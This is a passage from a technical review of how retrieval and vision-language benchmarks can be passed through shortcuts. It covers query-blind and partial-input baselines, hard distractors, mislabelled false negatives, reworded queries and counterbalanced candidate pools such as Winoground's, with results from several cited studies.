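| Qwen2.5-1.5B, exact match | 51.5 | 22.0 | 26.5 | 4.5 (−0.5 to 9.5) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, F1 | 0.683 | 0.387 | 0.455 | 0.068 (0.015 to 0.122) |

The share of responses that contained the right answer anywhere also rose, by 7 points for Phi-2 and 9 for Qwen. The number of excerpts stayed the same and their total length hardly changed, so these gains are evidence that relevant-looking distractors make the task harder in a way that extra text alone does not.

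The replacement recovered less than a quarter of the accuracy the models had lost to the 19 hard distractors. The four hard distractors that remained in the far-rank condition may have caused some of the remaining loss, so it can't all be attributed to length. Testing the correct excerpt with 19 far-rank distractors would give a better estimate of the effect of length.

The size of the gain also depended on the length of the excerpts. With excerpts of 80 words, Qwen's gain in exact match disappeared and its gain in F1 fell to 0.020. Repantis and colleagues suggest that longer excerpts preserve more of the context supporting the answer, which makes the correct excerpt easier to distinguish from the others.

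## What do checks on the query and the correct item add?

Changing the distractors cannot expose a shortcut that works in every pool, such as a spelling that only correct items have. Other experiments keep the distractors and change the query or the correct item:

| Change | What it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the query | Candidates that give away the answer by themselves | An empty query may be so unusual that a low score means little |
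| Blank one part of the query | A remaining part that is enough on its own | The blank may itself affect the ranking |
| Use a query that names nothing specific | Cues in the candidates, with a normal-looking input | The query may still hint at the type of answer |
| Use another item's query | A model that ignores the query | The wrong query may partly fit the correct item |
| Reword the correct item | A model that recognises the original wording | The new wording may be less natural or slightly less accurate |

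### Removing the query

The simplest measure is the share of a model's score that survives when the query is gone, but guessing inflates it. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, subtracts the chance level c from both scores:

retention = (score without the image − c) / (score with the image − c)

If a model scores 60 percent with the image and 50 percent without it, the raw ratio is 0.83. Retention, which subtracts chance from both scores before dividing, is 0.71 if chance is 25 percent and zero if chance is 50 percent. For one small model, the raw ratios on the benchmarks BLINK and MathVerse were nearly the same (0.83 and 0.85), but retention was 0.27 on BLINK and 0.66 on MathVerse.

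A model can have low retention without using the query's details. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Seeing without Looking* with yes/no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. Without the photograph, seven models scored near chance. But when the researchers blacked out only the object, the models still answered yes for 67 to 94 percent of the photographs. When the researchers replaced the object with an unrelated one, the six models tested answered yes for 27 to 63 percent. The rest of the scene was often enough to produce a yes. Likewise, removing the whole query from a retrieval benchmark does not detect coarse matching.

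Removing one input also misses cues that appear only when a model combines both. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) reports such cues in SNLI, a test of whether one sentence (the premise) supports, contradicts or leaves open another (the hypothesis). A classifier scored 70.1 percent from the hypothesis alone. Adding only the premise's last noun raised this to 74.6 percent and corrected 15 percent of the classifier's earlier errors. For instance, "camera" in the premise and "crying" in the hypothesis pointed to a contradiction, because children in the training examples tended to smile at cameras.

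Removing information can even raise a score. *PURE* (2026) tests whether models can match the identities of items in listings. On one of its tasks, removing the listings' titles raised the accuracy of all ten models, by 8.2 points on average. The paper attributes this to models sometimes mistaking harmless differences in wording for differences in identity. A small change in score after removal can therefore hide a large benefit and a large harm that cancel out.

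Researchers can check whether a blank input is misleading by trying several replacements. In *VIDA* (2026), a translation test with sentences that are ambiguous without a picture, removing the picture or substituting a random one lowered two strong models' scores by 8.3 to 10.4 points. Because a random picture is a normal input, the drop is unlikely to come only from the model receiving an unusual input. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) reports that replacing image features with zeros worked about as well as a learned blank in its method for reducing errors. On MassSpecGym, however, zeros and an average spectrum gave very different scores for the same retriever.

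### Blanking half of a composed query

When all queries share one corpus, researchers learn more from removing part of the query than from removing all of it, because without a query the ranking is fixed, and one fixed ranking can't be right for many queries. Attimonelli, De Bellis and colleagues (2026) removed part of the query in composed image retrieval, where the query is a photograph plus a text describing a change to it. Their audit, *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?*, covered four benchmarks and eleven retrievers.

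For the instruction "Add three more dogs", one retriever ranked the correct image first when given both the text and the photograph, 222nd when given only the text, and 610th when given only the photograph. For "Change to a barber shop and include only men posing for photograph", the same retriever ranked the correct image first when given only the text and fourth when given both.

In the audit, a query counts as a shortcut query if at least one retriever ranks a correct image in the top ten using only the text or only the photograph. In the text-only test, a black image replaced the photograph. The remaining queries count as needing both parts if at least one retriever succeeds with the full query, and as unsolved if none does.

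| Benchmark | Queries | Shortcut | Needs both parts | Unsolved | Composition gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRR (everyday scenes) | 4,170 | 83.6% | 6.5% | 9.9% | 0.14 |
| CIRCO (varied scenes) | 220 | 74.5% | 24.1% | 1.4% | 0.47 |
| LaSCo (varied scenes) | 30,031 | 38.7% | 6.9% | 54.5% | 0.07 |
| FashionIQ (clothing) | 6,003 | 32.2% | 24.4% | 43.4% | 0.30 |

Each retriever is scored by NDCG over the whole collection, once with the full query and once with each half alone. The composition gap is 1 minus the ratio of the better half-query score to the full-query score, averaged over the retrievers. A gap near zero means that one half of the query works almost as well as both.

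A black image could itself push dark pictures up the ranking, and if it did, the audit missed some text shortcuts. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Breaking the Visual Shortcuts in Multimodal Knowledge-Based Retrieval* by training a retriever without the text. Their queries are a photograph and a question, and the correct item is an encyclopedia article. On the existing benchmark EVQA, where the photograph shows the article's subject, the image-only retriever kept nearly 90 percent of the full version's recall. However, retraining measures what a model can learn from half the query, which may differ from what a model trained on the full query uses.

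Lee and colleagues then built a benchmark, RETINA, in which the photograph shows something related to the article's subject. For example, a photograph of Detroit might accompany a question whose answer is in the article on Michigan Central Station. On RETINA, leaving out the text cut the recall of their own retriever by nearly half. An older retriever, MuKA, ranked an article about the pictured thing first more often than the correct article, which is direct evidence that it relied too heavily on the photograph.

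### Does "at least one retriever" overstate the problem?

The shortcut rates in composed image retrieval overestimate how often any one model can use a shortcut. Each query is tested with eleven retrievers and two half-queries, so it has 22 chances to count as a shortcut. Suppose the text narrows the collection to 100 equally plausible images. One retriever would have a 10 percent chance of ranking the correct image in its top ten, but the chance that at least one of eleven independent retrievers would do so is 69 percent. Real retrievers tend to make similar choices, so the actual effect is smaller.

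A single retriever can still solve a substantial share of queries from half the input. On CIRR, the most successful retriever solved 64.4 percent of queries this way, while 83.6 percent were solved by at least one of the eleven tested. On CIRCO, individual retrievers solved 21 to 27 percent of queries from the photograph alone, while 50 percent were solved by at least one.

Attimonelli and colleagues recalculated the rates after leaving out each retriever in turn. The CIRR rate stayed between 82.7 and 83.2 percent, so no single retriever was responsible for the result. Ten retrievers were always left, however, so this check doesn't remove the effect of combining many of them. Changing the cutoff matters more, since the CIRR rate is 75.4 percent for the top five and 89.7 percent for the top twenty. A top-ten cutoff also counts queries where a model can find a handful of good candidates from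 the text but would still need the photograph to rank the right one first.

CIRCO's shortcut rate is almost as high as CIRR's, but its composition gap is more than three times as large, so a typical retriever benefits much more from having both parts of the query on CIRCO. For CIRR, the two measures agree. Rzen-Embed, one of the best retrievers on CIRR, had a Recall@10 of 56.7 percent there with the text alone and 70.1 percent with the full query. On LaSCo, it did slightly better with the text alone (13.6 percent) than with the full query (12.8 percent).

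The "at least one" rule makes sense for filtering, which aims to remove any query that some model could solve from half the input. Comparing the same retriever's performance on full and partial queries would better estimate how much a benchmark rewards shortcuts.

### What was left after filtering

Nine annotators checked 4,741 of the queries that no retriever had solved using half the input, and judged 1,689 (35.6 percent) valid. They checked all such queries in CIRR and CIRCO and samples from the other two benchmarks. They judged 303 of 685 queries valid in CIRR and 42 of 56 in CIRCO.

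Most of the invalid queries were too broad, meaning at least ten images in the collection could plausibly satisfy each one. A retriever could return ten good matches and still miss the labelled one, so many of the apparently hard queries were hard because of false negatives. The exact numbers are uncertain, because the nine annotators were unanimous on only 44 percent of the 50 queries they all labelled. Nobody checked the shortcut queries in the same way, so the audit doesn't show whether those were any better written.

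On CIRR, Qwen3-VL-8B's Recall@10 fell from 70.1 percent on the full benchmark to 17.2 percent without the shortcut queries, and was 24.1 percent on the valid queries. Attimonelli and colleagues think the original score overestimates the model's ability to combine text and image. The drop doesn't measure the size of that overestimate, because the filter removed queries that were easy for any reason. A model may combine text and image properly even when one alone would have been enough.

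### An uninformative query and a marked distractor

Replacing the query with an uninformative one keeps the input looking normal. *What Should an Agent Remember?* (Huang, 2026) studies how AI agents choose which stored facts to use. It combines query replacement with a change to the distractors.

Each test gave the system ten facts in the form "The [subject] is [value]", three of which were distractors that no query asked about. The system returned three facts for each query. An informative query named the subject of the correct fact. The uninformative query was always "What is the value?", and none of the facts contained the word "value".

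One selection rule ignored the query and returned the three most recent facts. Another ranked facts by the words they shared with the query and broke ties by recency. A third used sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning. The table shows how often the correct fact was among the three returned when the system had kept all ten:

| Query | Distractors | Most recent | Shared words | Embeddings |
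|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | Unmarked | 31.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Uninformative | Unmarked | 31.3% | 31.3% | 42.0% |
| Uninformative | Marked with a prefix | 31.3% | 41.2% | – |

Every fact shared the same number of words with the uninformative query, so the shared-words rule used its tie-break and gave exactly the same result as recency.

Huang then added a fixed prefix to the distractors, which raised recall for the shared-words rule by 9.8 points, with a 95 percent interval of 7.7 to 12.2. The rule scores each fact by dividing the number of words it shares with the query by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "The colour is red" and "What is the value?" share two of six words, for a score of 0.33. A one-word prefix lowers that to two of seven, or 0.29, so every marked distractor ranks below every real fact. Choosing three of the seven real facts at random would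 succeed 42.9 percent of the time, which is close to the 41.2 percent observed.

Locating the cue required both manipulations. With informative queries, the shared-words rule already scored 100 percent, so adding the prefix could not have raised its score. With uninformative queries, any score above chance had to come from the candidates, but testing only marked distractors would not have shown which property of the candidates produced it. Adding the prefix while keeping everything else fixed identified that property.

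The embeddings reached 42.0 percent without any prefix. None of the facts they returned were distractors, although distractors made up 30 percent of the list. The distractors' subjects came from a separate vocabulary, which apparently let the embeddings separate distractors from the other facts. Drawing all the subjects from one vocabulary would test this explanation.

These flaws had occurred in an earlier version of the evaluation, where a faulty template left the queries without the word that identified the fact, and the distractors carried a marker. The new tests are small and artificial, so the 9.8 points are weak evidence of how large such effects are elsewhere. Huang also ran the informative version on SQuAD passages, where the embeddings found the correct sentence 97.7 percent of the time. Many of the distractors came from unrelated passages, so topic matching may account for much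 of that score.

### A query with a different right answer

A wrong query is a more natural input than a blank one, but it may still carry useful information, as wrong spectra with the right mass did on MassSpecGym. A stricter test is to edit the query so that a different answer becomes correct. A model that ignores the query will then keep its old answer, which is now wrong.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) used this test in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took SNLI examples that simple models could label correctly, mostly from the hypothesis alone or from word patterns, and rewrote the premise to change the correct label. A model trained on ordinary SNLI data labeled 73 percent of 300 edited examples correctly, so it had learned to use the premise, even though a version that saw only part of the input scored 70 percent on the normal test.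 Its accuracy was 90 percent when the label changed from contradiction to entailment, but 42 percent when it changed from neutral to entailment. Retrieval researchers can run a similar test by keeping one pool of items fixed and changing the query so that each item is the correct answer in turn.

### Rewording the correct item

When researchers change only the distractors, a model can do well on every version of the test by recognising the correct item's unchanged wording. Rewording the correct item without changing its meaning exposes such a model.

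When Kamath and colleagues required models to rank both the correct caption and a correct rewording of it above the wrong caption, CLIP's accuracy fell by 12.9 points, averaged over replaced and swapped words. The largest drop among models trained on hard distractors was 38.7 points, for DAC-LLM on replaced words. People scored 97 percent on replacements and 100 percent on swaps, with or without the rewording.

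Part of each drop is automatic, because chance is lower with three captions. The last two columns correct for this by putting chance at 0 and a perfect score at 100:

| Model, replaced words | Two captions | Three captions | Two, corrected | Three, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% | 23 | 20 |
| NegCLIP | 68.6% | 52.1% | 37 | 28 |
| SVLC | 76.6% | 44.5% | 53 | 17 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6% | 48.9% | 75 | 23 |
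| CLIP trained on hard distractors | 73.9% | 55.7% | 48 | 34 |
| The same, with rewordings added | 69.0% | 58.0% | 38 | 37 |

CLIP's score hardly changes after the correction, and on swapped words it rises from 21 to 24. Its 12.9-point drop therefore comes mostly from the harder format. The drops for SVLC and DAC-LLM, both trained on captions with replaced words, are much too large to be explained by the format. A model that only detected edits would score 100 percent with two captions. With three, it would always rank the original first but have to guess between the two edited captions, so it would score 50 percent. DAC-LLM's scores are close to these.

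Training on both correct rewordings and wrong edits nearly removed the corrected drop, but the benefit depended on the kind of edit. A version trained only on replaced words ranked the wrong caption between the two correct ones for 26.5 percent of swaps, compared with 21.7 percent for ordinary CLIP. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) also trains with several correct captions alongside hard distractors.

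Rewordings can introduce new cues. Kamath and colleagues changed "brown grass" to "chestnut grass". The new phrase is accurate, but a model might score it lower because it is rare. Using several rewordings of each caption, some of them as natural as the original, would reduce this problem.

*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (Lee, 2025) tested nine models on 40,000 images and measured separately how their scores changed when a caption was reworded and when it was made wrong. For one CLIP model, rewording changed the score by 0.008 on average, while changing an object, colour or number lowered it by 0.024. This model scored the original caption above the wrong one 87 percent of the time. For a small SigLIP model, rewording changed the score by 0.055, and the original scored above the wrong caption only 47 percent of the time.

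Many of the rewordings were an easy test because they only added a phrase such as "a photo of". With more substantial rewording, the change in score more than doubled for EVA02-CLIP, the most stable model. Surprisingly, SigLIP2 preferred the original caption only 65 percent of the time here, although it was among the best models against handcrafted distractors in the experiments by Beňová and colleagues. The model versions, the edits or the way the researchers ran the models may explain the difference.

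Researchers can reword the query too. In *PSF-Med* (2026), models that answer questions about medical images often changed their answers when a question was rephrased with the same clinical meaning. How often this happened varied elevenfold between models on the same benchmark, and the type of rephrasing often had more effect than the choice of model. A retrieval score based on one wording per query may therefore depend partly on that wording, even if the candidate pool has no shortcut.

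## What does a good or bad result establish about genuine retrieval?

### When a blind baseline succeeds

A high score from a query-blind baseline shows that a model could pass the benchmark without the query, but not that any other model passed that way. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which studies language models that judge where an AI agent's work went wrong, applies the same reasoning to any baseline that sees only part of the input.

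Comparing total scores doesn't settle whether a model relies on the cue. Suppose a blind baseline gets 60 of 100 queries right and a retriever gets 70. The retriever may have gotten the same 60 right plus 10 others, or only 35 of those 60 plus 35 others. In the second case, it missed 25 queries that the cue alone would have solved, so it can't have been following the cue consistently. The first case is ambiguous, because a model that matched content perfectly would also get those 60 right.

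A more direct test changes the cue but not the right answer, so any change in the model's choice must come from the cue. Researchers can also keep the cue and change the part of the input that the baseline ignores, as Srikanth and Rudinger did with premises. Their neural model was right on 73 percent of the edited examples, compared with 16 percent for a model that used only words and short phrases.

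Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated this kind of test by replacing one part of each input with the same part of a randomly chosen example. Across ten datasets, how much models relied on the unchanged part depended mainly on the dataset. With more worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 became more accurate on the ordinary test but less likely to change its answer after a replacement. A model's benchmark score can therefore rise even as it relies more on a shortcut.

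### When a blind baseline scores at chance

A baseline that scores at chance rules out only the cues it can detect. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis in a version of SNLI. Each word appeared equally often with every label, but the two words together determined the label. A baseline that reads only one sentence therefore scores at chance, even though a model that reads both can score 100 percent without understanding either sentence.

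Suppose each query in a retrieval benchmark carried the same file number as its correct item. A model could then reach 100 percent Recall@1 just by comparing the numbers. A model that ranked 100 candidates without the query would score only 1 percent, because the numbers are arbitrary and don't reveal the correct item on their own.

Filtering a benchmark with blind models has the same limit. SWAG, a test of predicting what happens next in everyday scenes, uses wrong answers chosen because they fooled a group of simple classifiers. BERT, a much stronger model that saw the full input, then solved the test easily. It may have found artefacts that the classifiers had missed, or it may have been better at the task, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

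### Matching the topic, then picking the centre

If accuracy stays the same when random distractors replace the hard ones, the model did not need the hard ones to find the answer. It may still have matched only the topic, since that works better against random distractors.

A listwise reranker could also combine two shortcuts by keeping only the candidates on the query's topic and then picking the most central of those. The table shows its Recall@1 on the three pools of 100 from the earlier comparison of strategies, where each hard distractor is the correct item with one detail changed. The last column is for a further test that uses a separate query for each of the ten similar items in the mixed pool.

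| Strategy | Mixed pool | Random pool | Hard pool | Ten queries, mixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the content | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Match the topic, then pick the most central | about 100% | 95% | 100% | 10% |

In the mixed pool, filtering by topic usually leaves the correct item and its nine edits, and the correct item is the most central of these. In the random pool, it usually leaves only the correct item. If one distractor shares the correct item's topic, the two are equally central and the reranker must choose between them at random. In the hard pool, every candidate remains after filtering, but the correct item is still the most central.

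The five-point difference in the random pool is too small to show which strategy a model used, because real content matchers also make mistakes. The imperfect content matcher in the earlier comparison scored 91 percent in that pool, lower than the combined shortcut.

A query for a different sentence in the pool exposes the shortcut. Suppose the pool contains "The Eiffel Tower opened to visitors in May 1889" and an edited copy that says "June". If the query becomes "Which sentence says that the tower opened in June?", the topic and the candidates stay the same, so the reranker returns the May sentence again. If each of the ten similar sentences has its own query, the reranker is right only once. A similar limit applies to rules that ignore the query's details in a shared corpus. If m queries on one topic have different answers, a rule that uses only the topic can't exceed a Recall@k of k/m.

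A randomly chosen query, like the random replacements used by Elazar and colleagues, would not work here. It would usually be on a different topic, so even a reranker that used only the topic would change its choice.

Passing this test shows that a model's ranking depends on the specific content of the query, but not that the model understands that content, because a program that looked for the word "June" would also pass.

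### How wrong labels limit a perfect model

When accuracy falls with hard distractors, the model may have relied on a shortcut that no longer works, or it may match content but not well enough to reliably distinguish close alternatives. It may also have made no mistake, because some distractors are false negatives (correct matches labeled as wrong).

Suppose each of N distractors has a probability f of being a false negative. A perfect model ranks every matching candidate above the others, but it can't know which match the builders labelled as correct. If the pool has J false negatives, the labelled item comes first with probability 1/(J + 1). Averaged over J, the model's expected Recall@1 is

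(1 − (1 − f)^(N+1)) / ((N + 1)f)

This is the earlier formula for a topic-only model, with f in place of the topic's share of the collection. In both cases, the model has to guess among candidates it cannot tell apart.

| Share of distractors mislabelled | 1 distractor | 9 distractors | 99 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.5% | 95.6% | 63.4% |
| 2% | 99.0% | 91.5% | 43.4% |
| 5% | 97.5% | 80.3% | 19.9% |
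| 10% | 95.0% | 65.1% | 10.0% |
| 30% | 85.0% | 32.4% | 3.3% |

If 2 percent of the hard distractors are also correct matches, the effect on a two-way test is small, but a perfect model's Recall@1 falls to 43 percent in a pool with 99 of them. A researcher who saw the model score near 100 percent with random distractors and 43 percent with hard ones could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had only been matching topics.

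The limit depends on how the errors are distributed across pools as well as on their average rate. With nine distractors per pool and an average error rate of 10 percent, the limit is 65 percent if the errors are independent, but 91 percent if they all fall in one-tenth of the pools, where every distractor matches.

A model can beat the limit only if it can tell which of the matching items the builders labelled. It may do this legitimately, because the labelled item is the best match, or it may have learned a construction artefact. A score far above the limit should therefore be checked with a query-blind baseline.

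### How often are distractors mislabelled?

The rate of false negatives varies widely between collections. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used two language models to look for false negatives among the hard distractors in popular training sets. They found at least one for over half of the queries in MS MARCO, about a third in Natural Questions and about 3 percent in SciDocsRR, a set of scientific papers.

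These are training distractors, but the same pools would make a poor test. A perfect model has at most an even chance of ranking the labelled item first in a pool with a false negative. If more than half of the pools have one, the model's Recall@1 is below 75 percent. The rates are rough because the final judge, GPT-4o, agreed only modestly with people (Cohen's kappa was 0.39, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

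In *ECCV Caption*, Chun, Kim and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers check image-caption pairs from part of the COCO collection, which labels one matching image for each caption and five matching captions for each image. Five models proposed the pairs, and the workers accepted 21,995 of the 43,200 they saw, including some that COCO had already labelled. After the researchers added matches from an earlier project, captions had an average of 8.5 matching images, and images had an average of 17.9 matching captions.

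If a caption fitted 8.5 images equally well, a perfect model would rank the labelled one first only about 12 percent of the time. The real limit is higher because annotators wrote each caption for its labelled image, and some of the new matches are only partial.

The corrections also changed the ranking of 25 models. The ranking under the new labels and a new metric had a rank correlation of only 0.47 with the ranking on one standard version of the COCO test. Chun and colleagues warn that an audit can introduce its own bias, because the models that propose the matches influence which systems later score well. They used five different models to reduce this effect.

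Careful labelling can keep the false negative rate much lower. For *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark of expert-level questions with text and images, people checked documents that the best model ranked highly and found rates of 2.5 percent on one group of tasks and 3.3 percent on another. The first figure comes from only 120 documents, so the true rate could be as high as about 7 percent. *Few Shots Text to Image Retrieval* (2026), whose benchmark has 16 hard distractors per query, estimates a rate of up to 2 percent.

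### Harder distractors or cleaner labels

A stronger retriever finds harder distractors, but it also finds more correct answers that nobody has labelled. Cai, Ai and colleagues (2022), in *Hard Negatives or False Negatives*, trace the problem to how builders collect labels. Annotators judge only the documents returned by an older retriever, so a better retriever finds matches they never saw.

Cai and colleagues found that this can cancel the benefit of harder training distractors. RepBERT finds 15 percent more of the correct passages in its top 1,000 than BM25 does. But a ranking model trained on RepBERT's distractors had a 9 percent lower MRR than the same model trained on BM25's.

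False negatives also make up a larger share of a strong retriever's apparent failures than of a weak one's. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) tested four retrievers on 858 questions from conversations and examined the cases where none of the top five documents was labeled correct. A language-model judge found that the documents contained the answer in 28 percent of these cases for the weakest retriever and 72 percent for the strongest.

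The judge was probably right about most of them. Kochergin and Konovalov checked this for three retrievers and found that a small language model answered 62 to 67 percent of these questions correctly when given the supposedly useless documents, but only 1 percent without any documents. For the second-strongest retriever, 41 percent of the wrongly counted failures involved a document that the benchmark's builders had chosen as a hard distractor for the same question.

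The weakest retriever had no labelled document in its top five for 71.6 percent of questions, compared with 18.4 percent for the strongest. Between the two, wrongly counted failures fell from about 20 percent of all questions to 13 percent, but real failures fell much more, so a failure by a strong retriever is weaker evidence of a mistake.

The same caution applies to queries that no model solves. On the composed-image benchmark CIRR, annotators working with Attimonelli and colleagues judged 54 percent of queries valid when at least one retriever had solved them using both the photograph and the text, but only 38 percent when none had.

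*ARHN* (2026) lists one remedy among the current methods for cleaning training data, which is to discard suspiciously hard distractors. Thakur and colleagues describe a filter that removes any distractor whose relevance score is above 95 percent of the correct item's. In a test pool, this filter would discard real distractors along with false negatives. It would also give the model that did the filtering a perfect Recall@1, because no remaining distractor could outscore the correct item. Similar models would probably score higher too.

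### What "genuine" can mean

A claim of genuine retrieval may mean only that a model beats a stated baseline. That is easy to check, but the result depends on the baseline. On MassSpecGym's formula track, MIST beats random ordering by 37 points and loses to PubChem's default order by almost 10. Neither comparison shows how MIST chooses its answers.

A stronger claim is that the ranking depends on the right part of the query, such as the fragments in a spectrum and not just the molecule's total mass. Researchers can test this by swapping or editing queries.

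A good result may also be used to claim that the model succeeds over a full corpus. Searching a full corpus is closest to real use, but the result may not hold for a larger one. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) compared complete systems for finding documents and answering questions from them. The ranking had already changed at 25,000 documents, and at 200,000 the system that led on small collections was 13.7 percent behind in NDCG@10.

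A model can meet some of these standards without matching queries to the evidence that answers them. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025), Dragon+, a widely used text retriever, had a Recall@10 of 0.74 on Natural Questions with a corpus of 2.7 million passages, but in another test it almost never ranked the document containing the answer first.

### Using the query but not the evidence

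Fayyaz and colleagues built pairs of documents for 250 factual questions, such as who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. For that question, one document repeated the game's name twice and then said that the game had received mixed reviews. The other named the publisher, Ubisoft, but placed that sentence between two blocks of unrelated text. Guessing would pick the document with the answer half the time, but the eight retrievers tested picked it between 0.4 and 8.0 percent of the time, with Dragon+ at 1.2 percent.

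Removing the query would not expose this problem, because the retrievers do use the query. They match the name of the game but give too little weight to what the question asks about it.

The two documents differ in several ways at once, so the result doesn't mean that retrievers ignore answers completely. When the documents differed only in their opening sentence, Dragon+ preferred the one that gave the answer, but the original Contriever, another retriever, did not. When both documents contained the answer, the retrievers tended to prefer the one that was shorter, gave the answer earlier, repeated the name more often or spelled it as the query did.

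Some of this preference is defensible, since a person might also choose a short document over one that is mostly about something else. But it can do harm. When the researchers added a false answer to the short document, the retrievers ranked that document above the one with the true answer every time. Language models given the false document did 34 percent worse than with no document.

At least one of these preferences comes from training. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) reports that retrievers trained on documents with the evidence near the start gave the highest scores to evidence near the start, and that training with evidence near the end reversed the preference. The preference was much weaker when the evidence was spread evenly across positions in the training data.

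Rewording a query can lower the measured strength of a retriever's shortcut preferences without necessarily removing them. In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each query, which reduced the average t-statistic for four of these preferences by 54 percent. The t-statistic is the average difference between two documents' scores divided by its standard error, and rewriting lowered it by making the differences more variable. Rewriting also failed when several preferences acted together.

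A retriever may favor passages that contain an answer it already associates with the query. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) tested this with short artificial passages in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*. For example, a query might ask where someone was born, and the model might associate that query with Paris. One passage says the person was born in Lyon, and another says the person works in Paris. In all eight retrievers, passages like the second tended to score relatively higher when the association was stronger. The correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.30, so the association was only one influence on the scores.

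### Are partial cues legitimate?

People who run search systems can reasonably object that a cue is not a flaw if it helps users find what they want. Bayes' rule supports them, because the probability that a candidate is correct depends on how common it is as well as on how well it fits the query:

P(c | q) ∝ P(q | c) P(c)

Suppose a spectrum fits a rare compound five times as well as a common one, but the common compound appears 20 times as often in a laboratory's samples. The odds are then 20 to 5 in favour of the common compound, so choosing it is right 80 percent of the time. A model that ignored how common each compound is would choose the rare one and be right only 20 percent of the time.

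This defence works only if compounds, documents or answers are about as common in real use as among the benchmark's correct items. Avigad and colleagues make a similar point about retrievers that search for an expected answer. This tendency can help a user who wants one well-known fact, but that user has the least need for retrieval. It can do harm when the facts have changed or a question has several valid answers. On QAMPARI, a collection of questions with many correct answers, every retriever they tested favoured answers it had already learned.

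A high score based on topic and popularity is evidence that a system will serve similar users with similar requests, but not that it can interpret a spectrum or recognise the passage that answers a question. In the laboratory example, the model that picks the common compound is right 80 percent of the time, but it is wrong every time the sample contains the rare one.

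## How can a candidate pool be built to block shortcuts?

A benchmark builder can block every shortcut that ignores the query by making each candidate the correct item for one query and a distractor for the others. This arrangement is a counterbalanced pool.

### Making every candidate the answer once

Suppose n queries share the same n candidates, and each query has a different candidate as its answer. A query-blind rule picks candidate i with some probability pᵢ, which is the same for every query because the rule never sees the query. It therefore answers candidate i's own query correctly with probability pᵢ. Its average accuracy over the n queries is

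(p₁ + p₂ + ... + pₙ)/n = 1/n

because the probabilities of picking each candidate sum to 1. Recall@k is likewise exactly k/n, since the top k places always hold k candidates.

The proof makes no assumption about how the rule chooses, so it covers a rule that picks the most central candidate, one that looks up PubChem's default order, and a model trained on thousands of other pools. But it requires the candidates to look the same for every query. If the builder always lists the correct item last, for example, a rule can find it by position.

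A counterbalanced pool blocks coarse matching only if its members share a topic. If ten passages describe ten different landmarks, a model that matches only the landmark answers every query correctly. If all ten describe the Eiffel Tower, the same model averages 10 percent. More generally, if a rule uses only one feature of the query, and that feature takes g different values among the n queries, the rule's average accuracy cannot exceed g/n, because it makes one choice for each value and that choice can be right for only one query.

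### Two photographs and two captions

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) has 400 counterbalanced pools. Each contains two photographs and two captions, one for each photograph. The captions use the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". Suppose a model ignores the photographs and picks the first caption 90 percent of the time because it is more plausible. The model is right 90 percent of the time for one photograph and 10 percent for the other, so it averages 50 percent. The same preference could give 90 percent accuracy on SugarCrepe, where the altered caption is never the right answer.

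Under Winoground's text score, a model solves a pool only if it picks the right caption for both photographs, so a model that always prefers the same caption scores zero. The image score requires the right photograph for both captions, and the group score requires both results. A model that assigns scores at random solves 25 percent of pools on the text score, 25 percent on the image score and 16.7 percent on the group score. The group figure is one in six because the two correct pairs must receive the two highest of the four photograph–caption scores, and there are six equally likely possibilities for which two pairs rank highest.

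All 19 models in the 2022 study had group scores below chance. The best reached 14.5 percent, compared with 85.5 percent for people. Most models scored zero when both photographs came from the same series. Thrush and colleagues attribute this to models choosing the same photograph or caption every time. A preference that ignores the query can't raise average accuracy in a counterbalanced pool, but it can lower the score of a model that would otherwise match some pairs correctly.

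Some of the pools also show why members need to share a topic. In 26 of them, the swap changes what the words refer to, as when "fire truck" becomes "truck fire". CLIP's text score was 80.8 percent on these pools and 22.8 percent on pools where the swap changed only a relation.

A model that sees both queries together can also use elimination as a shortcut. In *Test-Time Matching*, Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) added up a model's scores for each of the two ways to pair the photographs with the captions and kept the pairing with the higher total. Counting a pool as solved when this pairing was correct raised GPT-4.1's result from 69.75 to 91.38 percent, and raised the result of SigLIP-B16, a much smaller model, from 10.25 to 67 percent. The chance of solving a pool by random guessing also rises, from one in six to one in two.

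A retrieval benchmark should present queries separately so that models can't answer by elimination. A model that knows one of two answers and has to guess the other averages 75 percent when the queries come separately and 100 percent when it can eliminate the answer it knows. Zhu and colleagues argue that the ordinary group score underestimates what models can do. That is a fair point about a test of matching, but someone searching a collection doesn't know that each item answers exactly one query. The benchmark should also keep all the queries from one pool together in either the training data or the test data, so that a model can't rule out answers it saw in training.

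### What counterbalancing costs

In a counterbalanced pool, each distractor needs its own matching query. ChatGPT wrote SugarCrepe's wrong captions, and nobody had to find photographs that matched them. For Winoground, four expert annotators had to search a commercial image library for a photograph to match every caption, and Thrush and colleagues list the time this took and the small size of the resulting dataset as limitations.

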